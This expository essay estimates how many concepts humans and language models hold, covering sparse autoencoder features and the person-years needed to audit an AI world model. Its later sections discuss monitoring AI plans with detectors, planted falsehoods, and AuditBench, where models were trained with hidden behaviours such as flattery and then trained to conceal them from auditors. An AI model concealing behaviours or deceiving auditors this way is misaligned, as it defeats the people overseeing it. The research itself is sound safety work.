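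In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* (2006), the physicists Collins and Jin describe a memory system proposed by Baum, Moody and Wilczek. Its 1,000 input neurons represent 50 properties of a person, with 20 possible values each. Each remembered person has one memory neuron, connected to the 50 inputs that match that person's properties. If a quarter of the properties are present, the right person's memory neuron receives about 12 matching signals, while an unrelated person's receives fewer than one on average. If the firing threshold lies between these two numbers, the right neuron fires and then fills in the missing properties.

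In this model, a person's 50 properties amount to 50 × log2(20), or about 216 bits. Each memory neuron needs 1,000 incoming connections and 1,000 outgoing ones, so the system uses about nine synapses per bit. The system can retrieve a memory from almost any quarter of its contents with a surplus far smaller than 600,000. Flexible retrieval may explain some of the gap, but nothing in this model suggests that it explains most of the gap.

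### Neurons that respond to one person or place

Some neurons seem to represent a single thing a person knows. Researchers have recorded them in people with epilepsy who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. According to *An extension of the localist representation theory*, one neuron responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It responded more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. Another neuron responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but not to pictures of her standing next to Brad Pitt. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that this second neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

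Since the 1960s, scientists have used "grandmother cell" to mean a neuron that responds only to one person or thing, such as a grandmother. If every concept had such a cell, or a fixed number of them, researchers might count concepts by counting neurons. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led many of the single-cell recordings in humans, does not believe he found grandmother cells, according to *The Value of Failure in Science*. The neurons he recorded responded on average to 1% to 3% of the pictures in a session (*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*), which suggests that each responds to many of the things a person knows.

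Stephen Waydo and colleagues (2006) estimated from the recordings that a typical neuron, counting those that had responded to nothing, would respond to about half a percent of the things a person could recognise. They assumed that a person could recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, the upper figure being Biederman's. A typical neuron would therefore respond to 50 to 150 things, far too many for a grandmother cell.

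Collins and Jin objected that this treats all the neurons as one population. They argued that any system of grandmother cells also needs ordinary neurons that respond to many things, because these must represent a face before a grandmother cell can recognise it. An average over both kinds may not describe either one. Suppose that 5% of neurons respond to a tenth of all things, and the other 95% respond to one thing in 100,000. The average is still half a percent, or 150 things per neuron for someone who knows 30,000. But the 5% would respond to 3,000 things each, and most of the others would respond to nothing the person knows.

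Collins and Jin fitted a model with two populations of cells to the recordings and found that fewer than about 5% belonged to the group that responds to many things. The others responded so rarely that they could represent 100,000 or more categories, enough for each to be a grandmother cell. This estimate depends on how many silent neurons the electrodes missed, which may be 30 times the number reported. A neuron that responds to one thing in 100,000 would have a 0.1% chance of responding to at least one of 100 pictures, so experimenters would almost never see it fire.

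The table shows how the number of things per neuron depends on the response rate and the number of things a person is assumed to know.

| Things a person knows | Neuron responds to 0.5% of things | Neuron responds to 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.1 |
| 30,000 | 150 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 1 |
| 1 million | 5,000 | 10 |

At half a percent, the neuron couldn't be a grandmother cell for any plausible number of things the person knows. At one in 100,000, it could be one if the person knows up to about 100,000 things, but not if they know a million separate facts. Researchers therefore can't use the recordings to estimate independently how many things people know, because they have to assume that number to interpret the recordings.

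It is also unclear what counts as a thing. The neuron that responded to both Aniston and Kudrow might represent *Friends* instead of either actress. Collins and Jin point out that a neuron that seems to represent a person might represent a remembered event involving them, in which case the count would have to include events.

*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports recordings of 1,415 neurons in patients who were learning a story. The neurons for people and objects in the story had responded to them even before the patients learned it, and became active together again during sleep afterwards. This suggests that the brain stores a new event by linking neurons for familiar concepts. If so, it doesn't need a new neuron for every event, and the number of concepts would be the one to use in the table.

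## How many features are found inside language models

Electrodes reach only a few of a person's neurons, but researchers can record every number inside a language model while it processes any text they choose. These models also cover at least as many subjects as a person knows about, and usually far more. For example, all 100 million statements in GPTKB came from GPT-4.1. Attempts to list what a language model represents are therefore the closest thing available to an inventory of knowledge as broad as a person's.

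In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found that a neuron typically responded to several unrelated things, so the neurons don't provide a list of the model's concepts. The usual explanation is that a network represents a concept as a pattern across many neurons, called a direction, and that it has more directions than neurons. Researchers call these directions features.

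### How researchers make a dictionary of features

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F.

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature for the current token. Training minimizes the error in the sum plus a penalty on the total of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it after what those texts have in common.

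Researchers choose F, the number of features in a dictionary, before training it. The dictionary's size alone, even if it is a million features, is therefore no evidence of how many concepts the language model has.

Templeton and colleagues made three dictionaries of features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features requested | Inactive throughout the sample | Features left |
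|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features out of the 34 million usually quoted. Some of the inactive ones may respond to things too rare to appear in the 10 million tokens sampled. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activity. The dictionary therefore left up to 35% of that variation unexplained, and it did not cover the model's other layers.

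These figures date from May 2024, and Anthropic has replaced the model several times since. The 2025 experiments described below used smaller models and smaller dictionaries, of up to about 131,000 features. Large totals can also come from adding up many separate dictionaries. *SharedSAE* (2026) gives the example of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of dictionaries for many layers of several models, which together contain millions of features. Such a total counts a concept again for every layer in which it appears. Companies don't have to publish their dictionaries, so larger ones may exist.

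### Which concepts get a feature

Some features closely match what people would call concepts. One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed the feature's strength at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Other features respond to transport infrastructure, sadness, or errors in computer code. But the dictionaries also include features for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for particular positions in a list, which people would not normally count as concepts.

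Claude 3 Sonnet can name many things that have no feature of their own in the dictionaries. It could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To find out why, they searched for features for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). The dictionaries nearly always had features for the common concepts and lacked them for the rare ones. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it appeared slightly less than once in every N tokens, where N is the number of working features, so slightly less than once in 12 million tokens for a dictionary with 12 million working features.

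By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include something that appears once in a billion tokens. The researchers expect the amount of training text to grow in proportion to the number of features, and the computation grows with the product of the two. If the share of inactive features stayed the same, training such a dictionary would take roughly 7,000 times as much computation as training the largest of the three.

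Many words that people know would fall below the threshold. In the Ghent estimate, a 20-year-old has met 234 million words in conversation. A word they had met ten times would make up about one in 23 million of these, so the largest dictionary would probably have no feature for it. The comparison is rough because conversation uses different words from the dictionary's training text.

A model may have a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A dictionary can therefore represent many more things by combining features than it has entries, just as Biederman's 36 parts could form millions of objects.

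### Why larger dictionaries divide concepts differently

The smallest of the three dictionaries had one feature for San Francisco. The middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. All three dictionaries came from the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, so the number of features in a dictionary is not a count of the model's concepts.

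Splitting would be a minor problem if larger dictionaries only added detail to a fixed set of broad features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a dictionary could be the definitive list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete, and made of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight dictionaries, doubling in size from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019.

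First, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary reproduced the model's activity more accurately, the added feature supplied something it had lacked. If accuracy fell, the feature duplicated something already there. They could usually predict the outcome from how closely the new feature's direction matched any existing one. By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding all the new ones reduced the error by almost 10%, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

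The error fell with each increase in dictionary size, by 18% from the first dictionary to the second and by 6% from the seventh to the eighth. The gains shrank, but the researchers did not find a size at which the list of features was complete.

Larger dictionaries also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can list these as six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can list all nine combinations, so that only "blue square" is active. Training penalises active features, so it favours the larger list, even though that list contains no new information. With ten colours and ten shapes, the two lists would have 20 and 100 entries. Vocabulary researchers face the same choice when deciding whether to count "flowerpot" as a word in addition to "flower" and "pot".

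To see how much merging had occurred, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of one of their dictionaries. It used 2,304 components, about four per feature, to account for 55% of the variation among the directions. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

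As a check, a language model read descriptions of a feature's components and tried to pick the feature's own description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, or 66% after correction for guessing, so most of the breakdowns made some sense. But the 2,304 components left 45% of the variation unexplained, so they can't simply replace the 49,152 features. And the components of "Einstein" look more like facts about him than like parts of a concept, similar to the properties people list when psychologists ask them to describe something.

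### Two training runs give two lists

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers. If the features were already in the model, different starting numbers should lead to much the same dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The two training runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting numbers.

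Paulo and Belrose then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing pairs to make the total similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its partner was similar enough in both the direction it added to the sum and the pattern that activated it. Only 42% of the features were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30% were shared.

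They trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia and found that on average about 35% of the features in any one of the nine had no match in the other eight. This is about 11,500 unmatched features per dictionary, or 103,000 in all. Even if the remaining 65% were identical in every dictionary, the nine together would contain at least 124,000 different features, nearly four times as many as one dictionary can hold.

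Estimating the total number of features from the overlap between two runs gives too low a figure, because some features turn up much more reliably than others. The features that were active most often tended to appear in all nine dictionaries, while the rarest usually appeared in only one. The method is the one ecologists use to estimate a population by catching animals twice, and it assumes that each run draws its features at random from a fixed list. Two runs of 32,768 that share 42% would then imply a list of about 78,000, which the nine runs have already exceeded.

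Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries trained on Pythia overlapped less as the dictionaries grew. If the model had a fixed list of features, larger dictionaries should cover more of it and so overlap more. The result is evidence against a fixed list, but it isn't conclusive, because longer training increased the overlap and the larger dictionaries may have needed more training.

The training method also matters. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a close match in another dictionary of the same size, and earlier work on GPT-2 found matches for more than 90%. Those dictionaries were mostly smaller and used the kind of penalty described above, whereas Paulo and Belrose mainly used a newer method that keeps a fixed number of features active. They confirmed that the older method gives more consistent results. However, a method can make the same arbitrary choices every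 time, so consistency doesn't show that a list of features is correct.

*Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a way to make features more stable between runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, and that other ways may be equally good. Many of the features that only one run found were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words.

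### What labels cost and how well they work

A list of millions of features is of little use until someone knows what each one responds to. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) considered this infeasible for people, so in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* they built tools that use language models instead. One model describes a feature from examples of text that activate it, and the tools then score the description. Their five new scoring methods were cheaper to run than the best earlier one.

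Paulo and Belrose tested each label on 200 texts, half of which activated the feature. Assuming each text is 50 tokens long and a language model costs one dollar per million tokens, scoring a label would cost about one cent. Scoring labels for the 12 million working features in Anthropic's largest dictionary would then cost about $120,000, not including the cost of writing the labels. Cost may therefore be less of an obstacle than accuracy.

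In the test with 200 texts, the labels for the Pythia features had an average score of 0.72 out of 1. A quarter scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. If the score is the share of texts that the scoring model sorts correctly, guessing would give 0.5, and 0.72 would be like knowing the answer for 44% of the texts and guessing the rest. Features that appeared in more of the nine dictionaries tended to have better labels.

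An even mixture of texts also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Suppose a feature is active in one text in 10,000, and its label gives the right answer 72% of the time whether or not the feature is active. Someone using the label to search 10,000 texts would flag about 2,800 of them, and at most one would be correct. A label with that score can help a person understand what a feature does, but they can't use it to reliably predict when the feature will be active.

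Part of the problem is that researchers tend to name features after their strongest examples. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues chose four features that were easy to interpret, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and asked a language model to rate how well about 1,000 texts matched each feature's label. The texts that activated the features most strongly fitted the labels well, and those that activated them less strongly fitted less well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes posted online, objects that most text that activates the bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that strong activity affects the model's output most. That is a good reason to name a feature after its strongest examples, but the name still doesn't fully describe the feature.

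It is also harder to test whether a feature responds every time its concept comes up, because nobody has an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check, which the bridge feature passed in several languages.

Newer methods improve the labels. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that descriptions in ordinary language can be vague and inconsistent, and replaced them with a structured notation that was about as accurate but shorter and more consistent. This should make duplicates easier to spot. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) used a language model to propose several explanations for a feature and test them on new texts. This gave better results than writing a label in one attempt, but takes more computation for each feature. *SharedSAE*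 could save some labelling by using one dictionary for several models, so that researchers can add a model without relabelling the features.

### What a model can put into words

Most of these features may not be what a person would count as concepts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations that a model can report in words. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts to remove whatever was specific to one context. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the work by analogy with the difference between thoughts a person can describe and the processing that adjusts their posture.

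In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the direction for "Soccer" was active. When they replaced it with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the representations of many concepts into a part made of these word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation. Replacing it with another concept's word part put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

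About 25 word directions were active at a time, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. This number is closer to how many things a person holds in mind for a few seconds than to how many concepts the model has, but only loosely, because several directions can belong to one idea. For example, after the model had read only the word "shark", directions for "whale", "fish" and "ocean" were active too. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, directions for only about six of the words it had already read were active at any point. When all 80 words belonged to one category, directions for nearly all of them were active after it had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached.

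The total number of word directions isn't a count of concepts either. There is one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so the vocabulary's designers fixed the number in advance. The basic method also misses concepts whose names take more than one token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases.

Their results suggest that a count of concepts should leave out many of the features in a dictionary. Only a small fraction of the features in a sparse autoencoder lined up with the word directions, and most of the others dealt with grammar and low-level bookkeeping. Removing those would lower the count, but nobody has shown by how much, or whether the remaining features would be the same from one training run to the next.

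Counting only what a model can put into words would also leave out some of what it knows. When the researchers suppressed the most active word directions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions, but its scores on trivia questions without answer options fell well below those of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. This resembles the gap between recognition and recall in people.

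## How large an audit of a human-breadth world model would be

Some AI safety researchers want to go beyond listing features and audit an AI system's whole world model. People, or tools they trust, would check what the model represents and whether it is correct. Whether this is feasible depends partly on how much there is to check. Estimates of human memory give a rough idea of the amount for a system that knows as much as one person.

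### Who wants to read a world model

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects that an AI that learns the way the human brain does would learn its world model from scratch, so no programmer would have written or labelled its contents. As an illustration, he imagines a network with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections. One connection might record that node 1,984,357 implies node 9,238,572 with a strength of 0.16209. This could mean that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody could tell that from the numbers. A plan would be a list of a few thousand such nodes.

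Byrnes accepts that people might be able to understand any one entry given enough time. But he thinks some may be hard to explain, such as the many small habits that make a salesperson charming. If each entry takes careful study, he doesn't see how anybody would get through millions. The system would also keep learning, so its owners would have to keep pausing it to inspect it again, and a less careful competitor would overtake them. He supports research on how AI systems work internally, but warns against relying on it alone.

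Thane Ruthenis, another AI safety researcher, proposes in *Research Agenda* (2025) to build a world model that people could read from the start. It would be written in a symbolic language and organised from the general to the particular, with no agent attached to act on it. He compares reading it to understanding a huge body of computer code while learning new physics from a textbook.

His method relies on compression. The shortest complete description of a large and varied body of data would record each regularity once, so a good enough compressor would have to find the regularities. Ruthenis would measure the description's length in a language people can read, such as Python. This should penalize anything like a neural network, because describing one in Python means writing out every parameter. He thinks a small group could make the approach work in three to five years, or at least within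 a decade. However, he considers the theory well developed for only one of the three problems he would have to solve, and has only preliminary ideas about one of the others.

Byrnes doubts that people could read a world model that an AI has learned for itself, while Ruthenis hopes to produce one that is easier to read. Either kind would still need checking, and the work would depend on the number of items and the time needed to check each one.

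### From numbers of items to years of work

If a reviewer works 1,800 hours a year, checking 50,000 concepts at ten minutes each would take about 5 person-years, and checking 10 million facts at one minute each would take about 93. Checking every pair of the 50,000 concepts at ten seconds a pair would take about 1,900 person-years, close to the 2,000 that Douglas Lenat's team spent on Cyc. Checking the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary at ten minutes each would take about 3,100 person-years, or about 1,100 if reviewers skipped the features that were never active.

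These figures assume that each item already has a readable label, that the reviewer can judge it in the time allowed, that one reviewer per item is enough, and that the world model doesn't change during the audit. The times per item are guesses. Ten seconds is enough to read a short statement and say yes or no, a minute is enough for a quick search, and ten minutes is enough to look through a set of examples. The table shows how many person-years each audit would take at each speed.

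| What reviewers check | Number of items | 10 seconds each | 1 minute each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 50,000 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Facts, low estimate | 1 million | 1.5 | 9 | 93 |
| Facts, high estimate | 10 million | 15 | 93 | 930 |
| Working features in Anthropic's largest dictionary | 12 million | 19 | 110 | 1,100 |
| All features requested for it | 34 million | 52 | 310 | 3,100 |
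| Pairs of concepts | 1.25 billion | 1,900 | 12,000 | 120,000 |

The smallest audit in the table would take one person less than a month, and the largest would take 120,000 years. Most of this range comes from the choice of unit. There are 25,000 times as many pairs of concepts as concepts, whereas the estimate of how many facts a person knows is uncertain by a factor of ten. Deciding what reviewers need to look at would therefore do more to settle the size of an audit than a better count of human knowledge would.

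Measuring memory in bits avoids having to decide what counts as one concept or fact. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, reading Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits would take about 15 person-years, and reading the 2.8 × 10^15 bits that synapses might hold would take about 43 million. These figures leave out the time needed to judge the information and assume it is as easy to take in as ordinary text.

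An 80-year life contains about 470,000 waking hours, or 260 working years of 1,800 hours. An audit longer than that would take more time than one person spends awake while acquiring the knowledge. The audits of 50,000 concepts and of 10 million facts at a minute each would take less time than this, and the audits of all the pairs and of the features at ten minutes each would take much more. A large organisation could complete even a 3,100 person-year audit in about three years with 1,000 reviewers, but the developers would probably have replaced the system several times by then.

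A world model that keeps learning adds auditing work for as long as it runs. Byrnes guesses that a person consults their world model about five times a second and changes it about as often. An AI that changed its model at that rate around the clock would make 432,000 changes a day. At ten seconds per change, each running copy would need about 240 full-time reviewers. Most of the changes would presumably be trivial, such as recording where someone left a cup, but the reviewers would have to find the important ones.

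### Whether the model's units match human concepts

The estimate of 5 person-years makes sense only if a world model as broad as a person's contains something like a person's 50,000 concepts. Ruthenis, building on work by John Wentworth, gives the best argument for expecting this, which is that the world itself is divided in ways that any good learner will discover. For example, someone who knows that a cell is alive and dividing can predict much of what its parts will do without tracking each molecule. Wentworth uses the example of daytime. The reading of a light meter outside a house can be used to predict the reading of one outside an office across town, because both depend on whether it is daytime. A system that learns to predict light readings would therefore benefit from representing daytime, whoever built it.

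Wentworth expects an AI to have some concepts that people lack, but he thinks people could learn them, just as someone from an isolated desert tribe who had never heard of snow would understand it on seeing some. If he is right, unfamiliar concepts would lengthen an audit without making it impossible. If a tenth of the 50,000 concepts were new to the reviewers and each took ten hours to learn, those 5,000 concepts would take 28 person-years, about six times as long as the original estimate for all 50,000.

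Some language model features match human concepts, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but larger feature dictionaries split concepts, and repeated training runs produce different lists. If every human concept were split into eleven features, as San Francisco was in Anthropic's largest dictionary, reviewers would have 550,000 features to check, which would take 51 person-years at ten minutes each. The lack of a unique list is a bigger problem than the extra work, because reviewers could approve every feature in one dictionary and still miss something that appears in another.

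Wentworth and Ruthenis could still be right despite these results, since a sparse autoencoder may be a poor tool for finding natural divisions that do exist. The examples that support them are also inconclusive, because a bridge with a name and a distinctive appearance is an easy case. Marti and colleagues found that people's concepts differ, so reviewers might disagree about what counts as a match.

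Researchers could avoid labelling every unit by starting from a model that people can already read, such as Cyc, and looking for the matching parts of the AI's world model. Byrnes expects the match to be fuzzy, with one entry corresponding to several and each model lacking some of the other's entries. He takes some hope from machine translation, because computers have learned to translate between languages without paired texts, using only similarities in how words relate to one another in each language. A similar method might match two world models, but it would work best for the concepts that both contain. Reviewers would still have to interpret the AI's unfamiliar concepts, which they most need to understand.

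### Whether reviewers can judge each item alone

A reviewer can easily judge many facts, such as "Trenton is the capital of New Jersey," without knowing what else the system has stored. Ruthenis argues that difficult knowledge can also be checked piece by piece. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, but they understand biology and economies by breaking them into parts and understanding the whole in terms of those parts. He infers that any true account of the world can be divided into steps that are each simple to someone who has understood the earlier ones. A reviewer could pick any part of his proposed world model, trace its definition back to familiar terms, and then work forward again.

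The difficulty is that a reviewer must understand the earlier steps before checking a later one. Somebody who opens a physics textbook at chapter 20 can't check it in ten minutes a page. If 100 reviewers divided the 50,000 concepts among themselves, and each first had to learn 2,000 others at ten minutes apiece, the preparation would take about 19 person-years, four times as long as the checking. The reviewers could reduce this by specialising, but then nobody would be well placed to judge claims that connect two specialties.

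Ruthenis also argues that readable world models must be possible because human minds contain them. He concedes that people may reach parts of their own world models only through intuition, but he thinks a model as understandable as a person's own would be good enough. It might well be good enough for that person, but an audit requires somebody else to read the model, and people often can't explain the concepts they understand.

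Numerical strengths are even harder to judge one at a time. A reviewer can't tell whether 0.16209 is the right strength for the connection between a tyre and a hubcap without knowing which other connections affect the same prediction. If two connections are both slightly too strong, their errors might cancel out, and two that each look reasonable might count the same evidence twice.

The estimate of 1,900 person-years for checking pairs of concepts is probably too high, because most pairs, such as "giraffe" and "mortgage", are unrelated. Byrnes's imaginary network has 100 connections for each node. At that ratio, 50,000 concepts would have 5 million connections, which reviewers could check in about 8 person-years at ten seconds each. This would find false connections but not missing ones. If a system had no connection between peanuts and allergic reactions, reviewers could check every connection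 it had without noticing the gap. To find it, they would need an independent list of the connections that should exist, and nobody has such a list for everything a person knows.

### Whether errors lie in single items

An audit of individual facts would find mistakes, such as the belief that arthritis is a disease of the muscles. A system that plans with a wrong fact will make wrong predictions. One participant in an online debate with Byrnes suggested that once people had mapped a world model, they could run a proposed plan through it to see whether the model predicted mass deaths. If the world model is accurate and separate from whatever chooses the plans, its predictions should be hard to fake. This is a strong reason to audit the world model even if nobody can audit the rest of the system.

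A system can make a harmful plan even if all its beliefs are true. Wentworth imagines somebody who designs a cheap fusion generator for home use but never asks whether it could be turned into a bomb. Every statement in the design could be correct, and a simulation wouldn't help unless somebody thought to look for that outcome. To look for dangerous combinations systematically, reviewers would have to check sets of items as well as single ones. There are about 21 trillion sets of three among 50,000 concepts, and checking them at ten seconds each would take 32 million person-years.

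A system can also store accurate facts and use them badly. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI, or secretly favouring a particular country. None of these behaviours requires false information about the world, so a reviewer could check every fact a flattering model has stored and find no errors.

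Ruthenis hopes to avoid this problem by building a world model without an agent, so that nothing in it would have goals. He considers this difficult because the process that produces a model that powerful might itself develop goals. His earlier essay, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, describes hypothetical tools that could access only an advanced AI's world model, letting people see what the AI knows and add or remove concepts. He suggests that if all the contents shared a consistent format, people might be able to interpret the whole model at once instead of entry by entry.

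A common format would greatly reduce the time reviewers spend reading, which is a large part of the 3,100 person-years for features, but they would still have to check whether each entry is correct. If the model stored each fact only once, as Ruthenis proposes, reviewers would have fewer entries to read, but a mistake near the top of the hierarchy would affect everything below it. Ten minutes might be far too little to check an entry that applies to all living things.

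### Checking a random sample

Reviewers could estimate how often a world model is wrong without reading all of it. If a share p of the items are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n items contains no errors is

(1 − p)^n.

If about 0.1% of the model's items were wrong, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 5% chance of containing no errors. So reviewers who find no errors in such a sample can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. At one minute per item, the review would take 50 hours. The required sample size is nearly the same whether the model holds one million facts or a hundred million, so sampling takes far less work than other ways of measuring the overall quality of a very large collection.

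Reviewers would probably find many errors. If a quarter of the statements were false, as in GPTKB, they would find about 750 in a sample of 3,000 and could estimate the error rate at 25%, give or take about 1.5 percentage points. They still wouldn't know which statements outside the sample were false.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch only 80% of errors, finding none in a sample of 3,000 would support an upper limit of about 0.125% on the error rate, instead of 0.1%. If they misunderstand a whole category of item, the calculation gives no protection against errors in that category.

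At an error rate of 0.1%, a collection of 10 million facts would include 10,000 false ones. These may be tolerable if they are scattered mistakes about minor rivers and actors. A few falsehoods would be much more worrying if somebody had planted them, or if a system had learned to represent something falsely because doing so helps it pass inspection. The table shows how likely a sample of 3,000 is to include at least one false fact, and how large a sample reviewers would need for a 95% chance. It assumes a collection of 10 million facts and one minute to review each sampled fact.

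| False facts among 10 million | Chance that a sample of 3,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 3,000 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 3% | 295,000 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 2.6 million | 24 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 9.5 million | 88 |

To be 95% sure of finding a single planted falsehood, reviewers would have to check 95% of the collection, so sampling would save them little work. If there were ten planted falsehoods, reviewers would probably find only two or three in the larger sample, although finding even one should prompt a wider search.

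Sampling also requires a complete list to sample from. Reviewers can draw features at random from a dictionary, but if they found no problems in the sample, they would still learn nothing about features missing from the dictionary.

Another option is to test how the system behaves in a sample of situations, which would also catch faults in how it uses its knowledge. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that there is no reliable way to extrapolate from a limited number of test cases to an unlimited range of uses. He thinks this makes large neural networks inherently unreliable, because nobody can produce and validate a workable theory of how one works. He proposes enclosing the network in a guardrail that people can prove is safe, whatever the network does.

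He is right that no sample can represent uses that nobody has thought of. But if future uses resemble the tested ones, the arithmetic for facts also works for behaviour, and 3,000 tests without a failure show that failures are rare in that kind of use. His argument is strongest for situations that differ from the tests, including those an opponent has chosen because they differ. A guardrail would help in those situations if people could define what counts as safe, which is easier for a machine that must stay inside a fence than for one that gives business advice.

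### Checking only what bears on dangerous plans

Reviewers could also focus on knowledge that could contribute to serious harm. If 1% of 10 million facts were relevant, reviewers would have 100,000 to check. At one minute each, this would take less than a person-year. Even at half an hour each, with time to consult an expert, it would take 28 person-years.

Somebody would first have to find the relevant 1%. Suppose that an automatic filter catches 90% of the relevant facts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would miss 10,000 relevant facts and send reviewers 90,000 relevant and 495,000 irrelevant ones, which would take about 5 person-years to check at one minute each. A better filter would shorten the list, but labels for features are often much less accurate than the filter assumed here.

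Checking plans as the system makes them would avoid having to decide in advance which facts matter. Byrnes suggests using detectors, perhaps one for each of 30,000 dictionary words. Each would be trained on labelled examples to signal when the AI's current thought relates to its word. Programmers could read these signals without using them to train the AI. If preparing the examples for each detector took an hour, the whole set would take about 17 person-years, and the detectors could then run on every plan. They would pick up a plan involving "poison" whether the idea was stored in one node or a thousand, so the units of the world model wouldn't have to match human concepts one to one.

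Byrnes thinks these detectors would give only a small and distorted view of what the AI was thinking. They would show that a plan had something to do with a hospital, but not whether it would help the hospital or close it. He is more optimistic about detecting situations that the AI's concepts don't cover well, for instance because detectors that usually agree have started to diverge. The system could then stop and print out what it was thinking. A person would still have to understand the printout, which might contain thousands of unlabelled nodes. At ten minutes per node, a plan with 3,000 nodes would take 500 hours to read.

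Targeted checks are most likely to miss things that look harmless. A list of dangerous subjects wouldn't include all the knowledge needed to design a fusion generator, or a small false statement about how a monitoring system works. Experts can extend the list as they think of new routes to harm, but it will cover only the routes they think of.

### What automated auditors find

Language models could do much of this work, since they already label features and judge pairs of concepts and properties cheaply. An automated audit might therefore cost little, but its results would not be trustworthy without a measure of how often the auditor misses what it is meant to find.

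Sheshadri and colleagues built their benchmark to measure this. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the assistant behaving as intended, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the assistant had shown the behaviour. Since the models often revealed the behaviour when asked, the researchers then trained them to hide it, either with examples of evasive answers or with those examples plus past answers that had revealed it, used as examples of what to avoid. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training produced 56 models.

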